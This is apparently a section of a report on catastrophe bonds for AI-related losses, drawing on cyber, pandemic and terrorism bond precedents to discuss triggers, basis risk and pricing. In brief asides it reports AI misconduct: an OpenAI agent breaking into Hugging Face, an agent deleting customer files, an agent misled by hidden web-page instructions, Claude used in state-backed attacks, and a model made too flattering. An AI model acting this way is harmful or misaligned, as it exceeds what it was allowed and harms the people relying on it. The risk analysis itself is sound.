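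The argument is weaker if AI makes the largest events bigger or more likely. CyberCube warns that shared dependence on a few AI suppliers could make claims more correlated. Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks* concludes from this that AI adds a partly unmodelled risk to bonds already in force. Cover for a year's total losses would also be exposed to frequent small attacks. In December 2025, Chubb sought to raise $150 million from the first cyber bond of that kind (Artemis, 2025).

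Investors in the PoleStar bond have a wide margin for error. If AI made cyber events of every size twice as likely, class A's expected loss would rise from 0.82% to 1.64%, still far below the 7% spread. The risk would have to rise about fivefold before class C investors could expect to earn less than the collateral alone would pay, and more than eightfold for class A. These figures assume that the original estimates were right, which no one has been able to check against a real catastrophe.

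Prices for cyber bonds around the announcement would show what investors thought, but no one appears to have published them separately. Spreads across the whole catastrophe bond market rose by 8.5% between the start of 2026 and 1 May. Artemis attributes that rise to the approaching hurricane season, which raises spreads every spring, so it is little evidence of how investors reacted to Mythos.

Beazley's new bond will provide the first good public evidence, but its price will need careful interpretation. Cyber reinsurance has become much cheaper, so a spread similar to last year's could mean that investors have become more worried about AI.

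CyberCube notes that insurers currently treat AI as something that worsens existing cyber losses, not as a separate class of risk. Bonds triggered by the sponsor's own cyber losses may therefore already cover some AI failures. If an outage at a large AI provider led to enough claims under Beazley's cyber policies, investors could lose money on a bond they had bought as cyber risk.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

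The pandemic bonds are more informative in one respect, because the kind of disaster they were designed for happened. The World Bank created them after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people while international aid arrived slowly. They were meant to provide money to poor countries early in the next large outbreak.

The World Bank issued $320 million of three-year bonds in July 2017. A $225 million class covered influenza and coronaviruses and paid 6.5 percentage points above LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate at the time. A riskier $95 million class covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases, and paid 11.1 percentage points above LIBOR. The Bank also arranged $105 million of swaps that transferred the same risks without a bond. Donors, including Japan and Germany, helped pay for the cover, and AIR Worldwide modelled the risk.

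The trigger was parametric, based mostly on figures from the World Health Organization. A coronavirus outbreak had to meet several conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
- It had killed at least 250 people, or 2,500 for the safer class to lose anything.
- At least 20 people had died in a second country.
- Cases were growing fast enough in the poorer countries that the scheme covered.

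COVID-19 passed both death thresholds and the second-country test by the end of February 2020, but the 12 weeks, counted from 31 December, did not end until 24 March. AIR announced on 17 April that the outbreak had met the growth condition on 31 March, when the death toll was above 36,000. The World Bank allocated the money in late April, about two months after the deaths alone would have justified a payout.

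Investors in the riskier class lost all $95 million. Those in the safer class lost only $37.5 million, or one-sixth of their principal, because the contract reserved most of it for influenza. They kept the other $187.5 million even though the pandemic was the worst in a century. The swaps brought the total payout to $195.84 million, the most the scheme could pay for any coronavirus.

The payment was also small for the number of countries that needed it. The Bank divided it among 64 of the poorest countries, about $3 million each. In March it had announced $14 billion of other support for the response to COVID-19, roughly 70 times the payment.

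Criticism of the bonds began before COVID-19. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed nearly 2,300 people between 2018 and 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people died in any second country. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the conditions delayed payment until it was too late to stop an outbreak, and that the money would do more good in public health systems. The conditions also meant that a country would be less likely to get help if it kept an outbreak within its borders.

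The World Bank defended the bonds by saying they were meant only for severe outbreaks in several countries. A separate cash fund for smaller outbreaks paid more than $60 million towards the Ebola response in Congo. Strict conditions also made the cover cheaper. Investors would have demanded a higher return if the bonds had covered any outbreak with 250 deaths in one country, with no waiting period, because a payout would have been much more likely.

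The bonds look better as a financial deal than as emergency aid. They paid investors about $25 million a year above LIBOR, or roughly $75 million over three years, and investors lost $132.5 million. The collateral was available when needed, even though stock markets had just crashed. But the scheme was meant to provide money early, and it failed to do so. The Bank did not issue a second set of bonds.

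An AI bond could fail in the same way, especially if it was meant to pay for emergency repairs or help victims quickly. It could also reserve most of its money for the wrong disaster. The World Bank's designers reasonably feared influenza most. Similarly, a sponsor that feared AI-assisted cyberattacks most might leave little to cover losses from a model that gave dangerous advice. Losses would also be harder to count, because the World Health Organization published daily counts of cases and deaths in 2020, even though testing was patchy, while no comparable body counts the harm from AI failures.

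### Terrorism, operational risk and liability

Pool Re has had a smoother experience with terrorism bonds. The government-backed British reinsurer was set up in 1993 after Irish Republican Army bombings led private reinsurers to withdraw cover. In 2019 it sponsored the first bond dedicated to terrorism, worth £75 million. Its fourth, worth £100 million, followed in 2026 and was the first it issued while an older one was still in force.

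The 2026 bond uses Pool Re's total losses from terrorism as its trigger. It has an expected loss of 2.52% and a spread of 5.5%, according to Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro*. Class C of Beazley's cyber bond has a lower expected loss but pays nearly twice the spread. Terrorism is also deliberate and hard to predict, so those features alone can't explain why cyber cover costs more. One likely reason is that a cyberattack can spread across the world, while a bomb damages a limited area. An AI bond would probably be priced more like the cyber bond.

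Bonds still provide only a small part of Pool Re's protection. Its 2026 reinsurance programme was worth £2.75 billion, more than 27 times the size of the new bond. Government backing seems to have made Pool Re an attractive sponsor without making investors willing to replace its reinsurers.

Credit Suisse's Operational Re is the closest precedent for a bond sponsored by an AI developer, because in both cases the sponsor's own conduct could cause the loss. The 2016 bond covered operational risk, which includes fraud, rogue trading, computer failures and internal mistakes. Zurich Insurance sold the bank a policy and passed part of the risk to investors, who put up CHF 220 million for five years. The bank wanted the cover partly because regulators required it to hold capital against such losses.

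Investors could accept this because the bank had to lose CHF 3.5 billion in a year before they lost anything. The bank had no sensible reason to take less care when the bond would pay only CHF 220 million after a loss that large. An AI bond could use the same safeguard if its sponsor was Alphabet or Microsoft. It would not work for a developer worth $3 billion, which would be bankrupt before the cover began.

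Liability insurance is harder to turn into a bond because claims take a long time to settle. In 2005 Oil Casualty Insurance, which insures energy companies, sponsored a $405 million bond, Avalon Re, that covered liability claims from industrial accidents. Few similar bonds followed. Investors now mostly take on liability risk through sidecars and specialist funds, often with an agreed date on which the insurer takes back any unsettled claims. This lets investors exit, but the insurer keeps the claims that take longest to settle, which for AI could include the largest lawsuits.

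This market has also had a serious fraud, involving Vesttoo, an Israeli start-up that matched insurers with investors for many kinds of risk, including liability. In 2023 insurers discovered that billions of dollars of letters of credit (banks' promises to pay) behind its deals were fake, and Vesttoo filed for bankruptcy protection that August. An AI sponsor could avoid this danger by insisting on the usual catastrophe bond collateral.

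### How far the comparison with AI holds

All these deals were small. The AI Frontiers proposal suggests raising up to $500 million with a first set of AI bonds, which is more than even Avalon Re raised. The four public cyber bonds of late 2023 together raised an amount near the middle of the proposal's range, but their sponsors were large insurers with years of claims data. Beazley took nearly three years and seven bonds to build up its $670 million, which was about 1% of the catastrophe bond market. AI cover could take longer to reach that share, since its first sponsors might be developers that investors have never dealt with.

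Investors also avoided ordinary losses. The Geneva Association found that they wanted exposure to rare, extreme cyber events, and the terms of Beazley's, Swiss Re's and Credit Suisse's bonds all reflect this preference. Someone else has to bear the first few hundred million or few billion dollars of losses. If insurers exclude AI from their policies and developers can't pay, a bond with a high attachment point would leave most victims of a moderate disaster without compensation.

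The cyber and pandemic bonds relied on one or two specialist firms to estimate the risk. Currat and colleagues point out that only a few companies supply cyber catastrophe models, which means many insurers and investors could make the same mistake. Investors in an AI bond would not yet have even a questionable estimate of expected loss to compare with its spread.

Preparing these bonds usually took decades. Cyber insurance had existed for about 25 years before its first bond, and Pool Re had existed for 26. The World Bank was much faster, issuing its pandemic bonds about three years after the Ebola epidemic began. It had donors to help pay the premiums, and it didn't need to make a profit. A government that wanted AI bonds soon could also help pay the premiums and forgo a profit. But the pandemic bonds are also the clearest example of a design that met investors' need for certainty better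 than it served the people it was meant to help.

AI risk changes faster than the other risks because AI models become much more powerful within three years. The number of people who want to commit terrorism in Britain might also change a lot in that time, but their bombs would be about as powerful as before. A developer that sponsored a bond would also have far more control over the risk than Beazley has over the criminals who attack its customers.

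AI losses could overlap with losses from cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism. If an investor bought an AI bond to diversify a portfolio of bonds on those risks, one event might still reduce the value of several of the bonds.

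## Writing the trigger that decides when investors pay

The trigger's wording determines whether an AI failure costs investors money on an AI bond, a cyber bond or both. A good trigger relies on facts that an outsider can check and neither side can easily manipulate. It settles within weeks, pays when the sponsor has lost money, and leaves little doubt about whether AI was the cause. All six main candidate triggers for an AI bond fail at least one of these tests.

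### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | Can an outsider check it? | Who could manipulate it? | Time to settle | Match with the sponsor's loss | Is AI clearly the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Yes | The sponsor, by how it settles | Years | Close for a developer, poor for an insurer | Usually, after a trial |
| The sponsor's own claims | Only with an audit | The sponsor, to some extent | Months to years | Very close | Often open to dispute |
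| Industry index of AI losses | Yes, if someone builds one | Almost no one | Months | Moderate | Depends on how insurers label claims |
| Hours of provider outage | Yes | The provider | Days | Fair for outages, none for harmful output | Doesn't matter |
| Withdrawal of a model | Yes | The provider | Days | Poor | Often unclear |
| An AI system gains resources above a threshold | Rarely | The developer, by hiding evidence | Days, once someone finds out | Poor | Yes |

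A trigger based on court awards suits a developer because lawsuits are the loss it wants to cover. According to the AI Frontiers proposal, such a trigger would be accurate but slow, leaving victims without money and investors in doubt for a long time. It would also miss cases that end without a verdict. A bond that counted only damages awarded at trial would not have covered Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. If settlements count too, the developer can settle with investors' money. For example, if a bond covers losses from $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion, a developer that has already paid $1.0 billion can offer victims another $200 million at no cost to itself. Making the developer pay a fifth of every dollar in that layer would give it some reason to bargain.

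A trigger based on the sponsor's own claims is harder to use for AI than for cyberattacks, because many AI claims will be made under policies that don't mention AI. The sponsor would have to do most of the work of deciding which claims AI caused, and it would also receive the payout.

An industry index avoids arguments about which developer was at fault, but the AI Frontiers proposal notes that sharing the cost of failures across developers weakens each one's reason to be careful. A bigger problem is that no one appears to publish an index of insured AI losses. Databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that these databases rely on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. A bond that paid after a certain number of incidents could therefore pay out because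 journalists had become more interested in AI. The study also has no data on what the incidents cost, and neither does a 3,054-incident companion study to the work of Leung and colleagues.

A model's withdrawal is public and easy to confirm, but it does not reliably indicate losses. When OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it made the model too flattering, a bond triggered by rollbacks might have paid in full, although no one has reported a large insured loss from the update. A developer that sponsored such a bond could also collect by retiring a model it no longer wanted.

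The last trigger in the table, also from AI Frontiers, targets loss of control. The contract would have to define a resource and what counts as gaining it without permission. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was seeking information, so it probably would not have met a threshold of $10 million in money or computing power. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's logs. An AI system could also cross the threshold without causing an insured loss, or cause an enormous loss with few resources.

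### Is a missing trigger the reason no AI bond exists?

Leung and colleagues conclude that catastrophe bonds for AI losses have not formed because the market has no accepted parametric trigger. Hurricanes have an outside cause, and their severity can be measured, for example by wind speed. There is no equivalent scale for a faulty model. Insurers could look for an outage, a rollback or the report that a provider publishes after a failure, but perhaps none of these tracks how much insurers owe.

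They are probably right about parametric bonds, but that can't be the whole explanation. By March 2025, only two of the 11 cyber bonds in one directory had a parametric trigger, according to Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025). Most of the others in the Geneva Association's list have a trigger based on the sponsor's own losses. An insurer could sponsor an AI bond with the same kind of trigger if it could show investors how much AI exposure it had and how often to expect large losses.

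Few insurers can do that yet, and a better trigger would not remove the problem, because investors would still want to know how often it would be met. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that, for bonds in general, someone still has to pay for an expensive risk assessment, and that AI companies know far more about the risk than investors do.

### How far cloud-outage cover reaches

Parametric cover for cloud outages is already growing. Hannover Re's cloud bond, Cumulus Re, grew from $13.75 million in 2024 to $20 million in 2025 and $35 million in April 2026. Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026) describes the latest bond, which lasts 12 months and covers sustained downtime at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud in specified US and European regions. Each region is assigned to one of three tiers based on the size of its potential losses, and each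 tier has its own payout formula.

During a large AWS outage on 20 October 2025, Amazon reported problems for almost 15 hours, but Parametrix told Artemis that services were completely unavailable for only about 2.5 hours. Amazon's repairs then greatly reduced the impact for more than half of the users in the region. Some customers could still have been without service for over 12 hours, long enough to claim on many ordinary cyber policies. The bond, however, reportedly has a 24-hour waiting period and a minimum severity for each cloud service. Parametrix reports that the bond paid nothing in its first two years.

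The severity test matters because duration alone overstates a partial outage. If a 15-hour outage cut off all users for 2.5 hours and half of them for the other 12.5, it was equivalent to 8.75 hours of complete failure. Ery and Koch describe the same improvement in storm bonds, where adding variables such as the storm's radius reduces basis risk without making the trigger less transparent.

Ordinary businesses can buy similar cover. AIG (2026) offers its US cyber customers an add-on that pays according to a formula based on downtime and its likely financial impact. Cover starts after two hours of downtime, with no deductible. Parametrix measures the downtime by monitoring more than 750 data centres and 9,000 technology suppliers. Cover like this can also pay quickly. FF News' *Parametrix Policyholders’ AWS Outage Claims Already Paid* reports that Parametrix gave its insurers a breakdown of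 the AWS outage within hours of its end.

Extending this to AI outages would be a small step. Parametrix already monitors services such as ChatGPT and suggests that insurers could use the data to sell cover for AI downtime. Covering harmful behaviour would be a much larger step. The cover AIG announced is for outages and downtime, so it would not pay if a model stayed online but recommended the wrong drug.

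aiSure, which the reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018, is the nearest thing to parametric cover for AI behaviour. A company promises its customers that its AI system will perform to an agreed standard, and Munich Re backs the promise. Leung and colleagues note that each guarantee has its own limit, which keeps total exposure under control. But a company can guarantee performance on a specific task much more easily than it can guarantee everything people might do with a general-purpose model.

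A bond's trigger could instead be based on a standard test. Suppose a monitoring firm asks a model the same 10,000 questions every day, and investors lose money if the error rate triples for a week. This would catch a general decline in quality, unless the provider had trained the model on the questions. It would probably miss rare, dangerous errors. If one answer in a million recommends a fatal dose, a test of 10,000 questions has a 99% chance of missing the error.

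### When the trigger and the loss don't match

Hurricane Beryl devastated large parts of Jamaica in 2024, but the country's $150 million catastrophe bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure did not meet the bond's threshold, as Xuan You explains in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*. The lack of a payout led to calls to rethink whether such bonds suit developing countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb ‘Black Swan’ Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025). Hurricane Melissa, which was even stronger, struck in October 2025, and Jamaica had received the full $150 million by December.

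Suppose an AI sponsor has a 2% chance each year of a large AI loss, and its bond has the same chance of paying out. Because of this kind of mismatch, the bond pays in only 60% of the years in which the sponsor has a loss.

| | Bond pays | Bond doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor has a loss | 1.2% of years | 0.8% of years |
| Sponsor has no loss | 0.8% of years | 97.2% of years |

Investors' chance of losing principal is 2% with or without basis risk, so they want the same spread in both cases. On a $200 million bond with an 8% spread, the sponsor pays $16 million a year. It recovers an average of $4 million a year, but only $2.4 million of that comes in years when it has a loss. It therefore pays $6.67 for each dollar it recovers in those years, compared with $4 if the bond had no basis risk.

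A looser trigger would leave fewer losses unpaid but cost more. Suppose a shorter waiting period makes the bond pay in 4% of years, including 80% of the years with a loss. The share of years with an unpaid loss halves to 0.4%. But the expected loss to investors doubles, so at the same multiple of expected loss, the spread rises to $32 million a year. The sponsor pays $10 in spread for each dollar it expects to receive in years with a loss.

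*NatPar* (2026) defines basis risk as the loss minus the payout and argues for reporting the whole distribution rather than a single number. In the example, if every loss and every payout is $200 million, the sponsor is $200 million short in 0.8% of years and $200 million ahead in another 0.8%. The average mismatch is zero, which hides the fact that the bond fails to pay in two out of every five disasters.

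### Drafting choices

A contract that covers losses caused by AI first has to define AI. The standard US exclusion defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues think this definition works for excluding AI from a policy. But it doesn't distinguish a chatbot that waits for the next question from an agent that makes plans and carries them out, and investors might want to cover only one of them.

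The contract also has to specify how large a part AI must play in causing a loss. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose, a nurse fails to notice, and the alarm on the pump is broken. The bond doesn't cover the injury if AI must be the only cause, but if AI need only contribute, the bond could cover almost any accident in a workplace that uses AI. Requiring AI to be the main cause is a reasonable compromise, but someone then has to prove that the AI's error mattered more than the nurse's mistake or the broken alarm.

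That can be difficult, especially without detailed logs. As Trout and colleagues explain, investigators may have to send the same prompts to the model without the customer's own software. They may also have to check the customer's training data, its instructions to the model and the documents the model retrieved. Some evidence may be beyond the customer's reach, such as a web page that misled an agent with hidden instructions and has since disappeared. Companies also have a reason not to investigate too thoroughly, since victims could use the report against them in court.

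The contract also needs a rule for grouping harms into one event. Suppose a fault in one version of a model causes $600 million in claims, survives into the next version and causes $500 million more. A bond that covers losses from $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion pays $100 million if the contract groups claims by fault, but nothing if it groups them by model version. Grouping by provider would be simpler but could combine unrelated failures. None of these rules fits a disaster in which agents from several companies react to one another and no single model is at fault. Trout and colleagues consider how to word the contract for that case an open question.

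The time window can matter as much as the grouping. If an AI service fails for 20 hours, works for two and fails for another 20, a bond with a 24-hour waiting period pays only if the two failures count as one. A faulty medical model could injure patients for 18 months before anyone noticed, and a 90-day window would exclude most of those injuries. Counting every injury until the provider fixes the fault would be fairer to the sponsor, but investors would not know how long an event might last.

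The calculation agent, the firm that works out the payout, is Parametrix for Cumulus Re. Parametrix also modelled the risk for the first bond, according to Artemis' *Hannover Re sponsors $13.75m Cumulus Re cloud outage catastrophe bond*, and helped to structure the 2026 bond. It has the best data, but relying on one firm means that a single mistake could affect the design, the risk estimate and the payout. Since 2025 investors have been able to follow the covered cloud regions on a live dashboard, which should make errors easier to spot, according to Insurance Journal's *Hannover Re Renews Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond, Structured by Parametrix* (2025). An AI bond could add a second monitoring firm and name an expert to settle disagreements. The expense seems justified after Mariah Re, where changing one storm's label cost investors another $88 million.

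War exclusions can undo the benefits of a simple trigger. Trout and colleagues report that Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude to attack dozens of targets in 2025, and that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If a similar attack shut down an AI provider, anyone could measure the outage, but deciding whether a government was responsible could take months and depend on secret evidence. An outage bond should either cover attacks by states or exclude them only if an authority named in the contract has blamed a government by a fixed date.

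Insurers have long refused to pay for harm that policyholders cause on purpose, and a bond needs the same exclusion for its sponsor. The exclusion should depend only on what the sponsor's managers intended. Otherwise, if an AI agent deleted a customer's files as part of its plan, investors could argue that the harm was intentional and therefore excluded. The exclusion should not extend to deliberate harm by outsiders, because that would remove coverage for most cyberattacks and all biological attacks.

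Finally, the contract has to allow for claims that are still developing when the bond matures. An outage bond might need only a few extra weeks, but a bond based on injury claims might need years, and investors dislike having their money locked up. One compromise is for the trustee to keep only what the sponsor might still need. If claims on a $200 million bond have reached $60 million, and an independent actuary thinks they could reach $100 million, the trustee could keep $100 million and return the rest at once. A final cut-off date would protect investors further, but the sponsor would have to bear anything that courts awarded after it.

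### Escrow first, a court ruling later

The AI Frontiers proposal suggests combining two triggers. A measured technical failure would put the money in escrow with a neutral party, who would release it once a court confirmed that the developer was liable.

The escrow adds less than it seems to, because a catastrophe bond's collateral is already in a trust account. It would only stop investors from getting their money back at maturity if a lawsuit were still under way. Victims would still have to wait for the court to rule.

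Requiring two conditions also leaves more losses unpaid. In the basis-risk example, the measured event and a real loss occur together in 1.2% of years. If courts found the developer liable in 70% of those cases, the bond would pay in 0.84% of years, and the share of years with an unpaid loss would rise from 0.8% to 1.16%. The advantage is that the sponsor would no longer receive money without a loss. Investors should therefore accept a much lower spread, but the bond would also be much less useful.

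A better version would pay part of the money immediately. For example, the bond could pay 25% when the measured event occurs, to cover emergency repairs and victims' urgent costs, and the rest could depend on a ruling or an approved settlement. Investors would sometimes lose the first 25% even when no one was liable, because recovering money victims had already spent would be impractical. They would want to be paid for that risk, but the bond would avoid the delay that made the World Bank's pandemic bonds disappointing.

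The second stage could be decided without a court. Leung and colleagues suggest a government scheme could begin when an official certifies an event and total insured losses pass a threshold. A bond could similarly give a panel of engineers and insurance lawyers 90 days to decide whether AI was the main cause. The panel's decision would probably be less thorough than a court's, but both sides could agree in advance to accept it.

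### Should issuers write their own triggers?

The AI risk bond proposal lets developers define their own triggers, and there is some reason for this because they know their systems best. But developers would be tempted to define disasters too narrowly, and investors would find it hard to compare the bonds. If one developer pays 8% on a bond triggered by "sustained false answers" and another pays 10% on one triggered by "unauthorised actions", the difference could reflect the developers' safety, the wording or both. The prices would then provide little of the information about safety that they are meant to provide.

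Courts would also take longer to establish what the terms meant. Trout and colleagues report that insurers still define a "cyber event" differently, and that ambiguous wording led to years of litigation. Secrecy can also slow learning. Blue Fin Re, a 2007 bond, covered the insurer Allianz against European windstorms, and its exact trigger formula is still not public, according to Ery and Koch.

A sensible compromise would be a published set of standard definitions. Developers would choose from these and set their own thresholds and amounts. A developer could add a new definition if none of the existing ones fit, but it would have to publish the wording. Investors could then compare most bonds directly, and the standard set would improve as disputes revealed its weaknesses.

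### A sample term sheet

The most feasible first trigger is probably a long outage at a large AI provider. The terms below are hypothetical but partly based on those of Cumulus Re. The sponsor is a reinsurer because it can't cause the outage and already covers the resulting claims under its cyber contracts.

| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | A reinsurer with a large cyber business |
| Size and length | $30 million for 12 months |
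| Collateral | A US Treasury money market fund, held in trust |
| Covered services | The main paid services through which businesses' software uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Measurement | Test requests every minute from 20 locations in the United States and Europe. A request fails if no answer arrives within 60 seconds |
| Start and end of an event | Starts when at least half of requests to one provider fail for an hour. Ends when fewer than 10% fail for 12 hours in a row |
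| Weighted hours | Each hour of the event multiplied by the share of requests that fail |
| Payout | Nothing up to 24 weighted hours, then rising evenly to the maximum at 72 |
| Maximum payout | All principal for the provider that the sponsor's customers use most, half for either of the others |
| Exclusions | Maintenance announced a week ahead, and outages caused deliberately by the sponsor. Attacks by states are covered |
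| Calculation agent | An independent monitoring firm, which reports within 10 working days. A second firm keeps its own measurements |
| Disputes | A named expert decides within 30 days |
| Extension | Up to 60 days, only for an outage or dispute still unresolved at maturity |

Suppose the most widely used provider fails completely for 30 hours, and then half of all requests fail for another 20. The total is 40 weighted hours, so investors lose (40 − 24) ÷ 48 of their principal, or $10 million.

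The bond pays nothing for harmful output, which could cause the largest losses. It could also fail as outage cover in several ways:

- An outage lasts 23 hours. Many of the sponsor's customers owe claims, but the bond pays nothing.
- Most businesses switch to a backup model within an hour. The outage lasts four days, and investors lose all their principal although the sponsor has almost no claims.
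- The test requests are short and keep succeeding, while the long tasks that businesses give to AI agents fail. A provider that recognised the monitoring firm's account could also give it priority.
- Many businesses reach the models through a cloud company. That connection breaks, but the provider's own service, which is the one the bond measures, works normally.
- A government orders a provider to withdraw its most important model, as happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The provider's other models still answer the test requests, so there is no outage under the contract.
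- The monitoring firm runs on the same cloud service as the AI provider, and both fail together. The second firm's records help only if it uses a different cloud.
- Businesses move to a fourth provider during the year. The bond then covers three companies on which the sponsor's customers no longer depend.

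## Setting a price without a loss history

The sponsor of the hypothetical outage bond knows what it is buying but still needs a price. Outages lack the long records that exist for hurricanes, so the sponsor and its investors must estimate the expected loss from weaker evidence, then agree on how much extra the sponsor will pay investors because the estimate is less certain.

### How little four quiet years prove

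No single AI failure appears to have cost insurers $1 billion or more since ChatGPT brought large language models into wide use in late 2022. If the chance of such a loss is p each year, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)⁴, which equals 5% when p is about 53%. Four years without a loss therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above about 53%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out probabilities above 2% would take about 148 years without a loss.

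Counting each developer separately turns five developers over four years into 20 developer-years, which lowers the limit to 14% for each developer. This calculation assumes that the developers are independent and the risk is constant, and both assumptions are doubtful. Trout and colleagues expect AI to change so fast that tables of past losses will always lag behind the real risk. If the annual chance of a catastrophe started at 1% and doubled every year, it would average 2.3% over a three-year bond.

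Smaller losses are more common, so a modeller could try to extrapolate from them. Catastrophe modellers usually do this by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve, to all losses above some threshold (Gomes 2026, *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*). In the distribution's simplest form, the number of losses larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), so a lower α means more very large losses. Suppose ten AI incidents a year cost more than $10 million each.

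| α | Expected losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 1 | One every 10 years |
| 1.5 | One every 100 years |
| 2 | One every 1,000 years |

Four years of such incidents would provide 40 data points. If the estimate of α were 1.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.0 to 2.0, which covers almost all the values in the table.

The trend in small incidents isn't a reliable guide to catastrophe risk either. Trout and colleagues describe an index in which reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The largest losses also seem to be growing, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death lawsuits in 2025. AI could easily become more reliable in everyday use while becoming more likely to cause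 a catastrophe.

### What scenarios and analogies can support

Scenario models can estimate how often a disaster happens as well as what it costs. For an outage bond, suppose that monitoring data show four serious outages a year at large AI providers. If one in 200 lasts long enough to cost investors money, the yearly chance of a loss is about 2%. If one in 50 does, the chance is about 8%. The outage rate comes from data, but the share of outages that last for days is mostly a guess.

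Scenario models are better at estimating what an event would cost than how often it would happen. They also show which guess affects the estimate most. For harmful output or a biological attack, even the first step would be a guess, and most published AI loss scenarios give no probability.

Analogies with other risks can suggest a rough price, and nuclear power is the most encouraging one. Trout cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from insurance premiums and found that insurers were assuming one serious reactor accident every 400 reactor-years. The latest US government report at the time estimated one every 20,000. For a bond covering 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies a 22% chance of an accident each year, and the government's implies 0.5%. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

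The insurers may have been partly lucky. Premiums include a charge for capital and uncertainty, so unless the study subtracted that charge, the insurers' actual estimate was lower than one in 400. Trout reports that the safety ratings from the insurers' plant inspections correlate with the regulator's reports. Nobody has yet shown a similar correlation for any rating of AI developers.

Cyber insurance is closer to AI insurance but has not been tested as severely. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, below the usual target of 40% to 60%. This suggests they can price a bad year. But exclusions and low limits protected them from the worst losses, which are the ones a catastrophe bond covers.

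Trout concludes that insurers price the risks they have recognised fairly well and other risks very badly. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 without much trouble. Business interruption insurers took heavy losses, partly because courts rejected what the insurers had thought were pandemic exclusions. For AI, this favours bonds with narrow triggers. Investors in an outage bond can lose money only from outages, whereas a bond covering all of an insurer's AI claims also exposes them to failures no one has thought of.

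### Asking experts and testing models

When data are missing, experts can estimate probabilities, and structured methods make their estimates easier to check. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. The researchers first estimated these values for attackers without AI, mostly from data on past attacks, and then estimated how the values would change if attackers used an AI system with a given score on two tests of hacking skill.

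Nine security experts took part in a Delphi study for one of the nine models, in which they made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. Their disagreement also grew as the test tasks became harder, which makes it harder to price a bond that has to cover future AI models.

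Errors in the four numbers can multiply. If each could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16. Even if the errors were independent and partly cancelled out, the result would typically be wrong by a factor of four, which is the difference between an expected loss of 2% and one of 8%.

The researchers also tried using language models in place of human experts, which would make it practical to produce many more estimates. The models produced lower estimates of the total risk than the humans did, with less uncertainty. That combination is dangerous for an investor, so human estimates seem safer until someone shows which are more accurate.

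Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. The figures also give the expected damage per year, whereas pricing a bond requires the chance of one very large event. A thousand small frauds and one enormous attack could do the same expected damage, but only the attack would cost bond investors money.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the same approach in more general terms. It follows the nuclear industry in relying on experts to connect measurements to probabilities, and it uses a questioning procedure designed to reduce overconfidence. The experts' ranges reflect only their own uncertainty, but a bond's price also depends on how much losses vary from year to year.

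Expert judgement is weakest for biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can draw on decades of breach reports and records of software flaws, whereas sophisticated modern biological attacks have almost never been attempted. Biological experts can still identify which steps would stop an attacker, but any precise probability they give deserves very little trust.

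Trout and colleagues suggest pricing ordinary AI policies using safety tests of the AI system itself. The insurer would estimate how often the system fails from tests under normal conditions, and how bad a failure could be from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the system. It would multiply the frequency by the cost of a failure and the amount of use, then adjust for the system's design, the industry and accumulation risk, and add a profit margin.

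Suppose a company's AI agent handles 10 million tasks a year and makes a costly error in one of every 100,000, and each error causes $500 of damage. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. If the insurer multiplies this by 1.5 for a risky industry and 1.2 for accumulation risk, and wants a margin of 10% of the premium, the premium is $100,000.

Estimating failure rates from tests works for errors common enough to show up in them. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million tasks takes about three million tests without a failure. A model that met this standard could still fail 1,000 times a day if people gave it a billion tasks a day. Whether any of those failures became a catastrophe would depend on the people and software around the model, which the tests may not include. Accumulation risk makes up most of the price of a catastrophe bond, and Trout and colleagues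 acknowledge that it is the most uncertain part of their formula.

Tests are more useful for comparing developers. Nuclear insurers have adjusted premiums by up to about 40% based on safety inspections, and some cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. A bond could include a similar discount even if nobody knew the exact probability of a disaster. Governments could help by sharing summary scores from classified tests that private evaluators couldn't run, such as tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

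### When two credible estimates disagree

Suppose these methods leave investors with two equally credible estimates of the yearly chance of a total loss, 0.2% and 6%. The expected yearly loss is their ordinary average, 3.1%, because an investor with an even chance of facing either risk loses that much on average. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining probabilities, would give only 1.1% and understate the expected loss.

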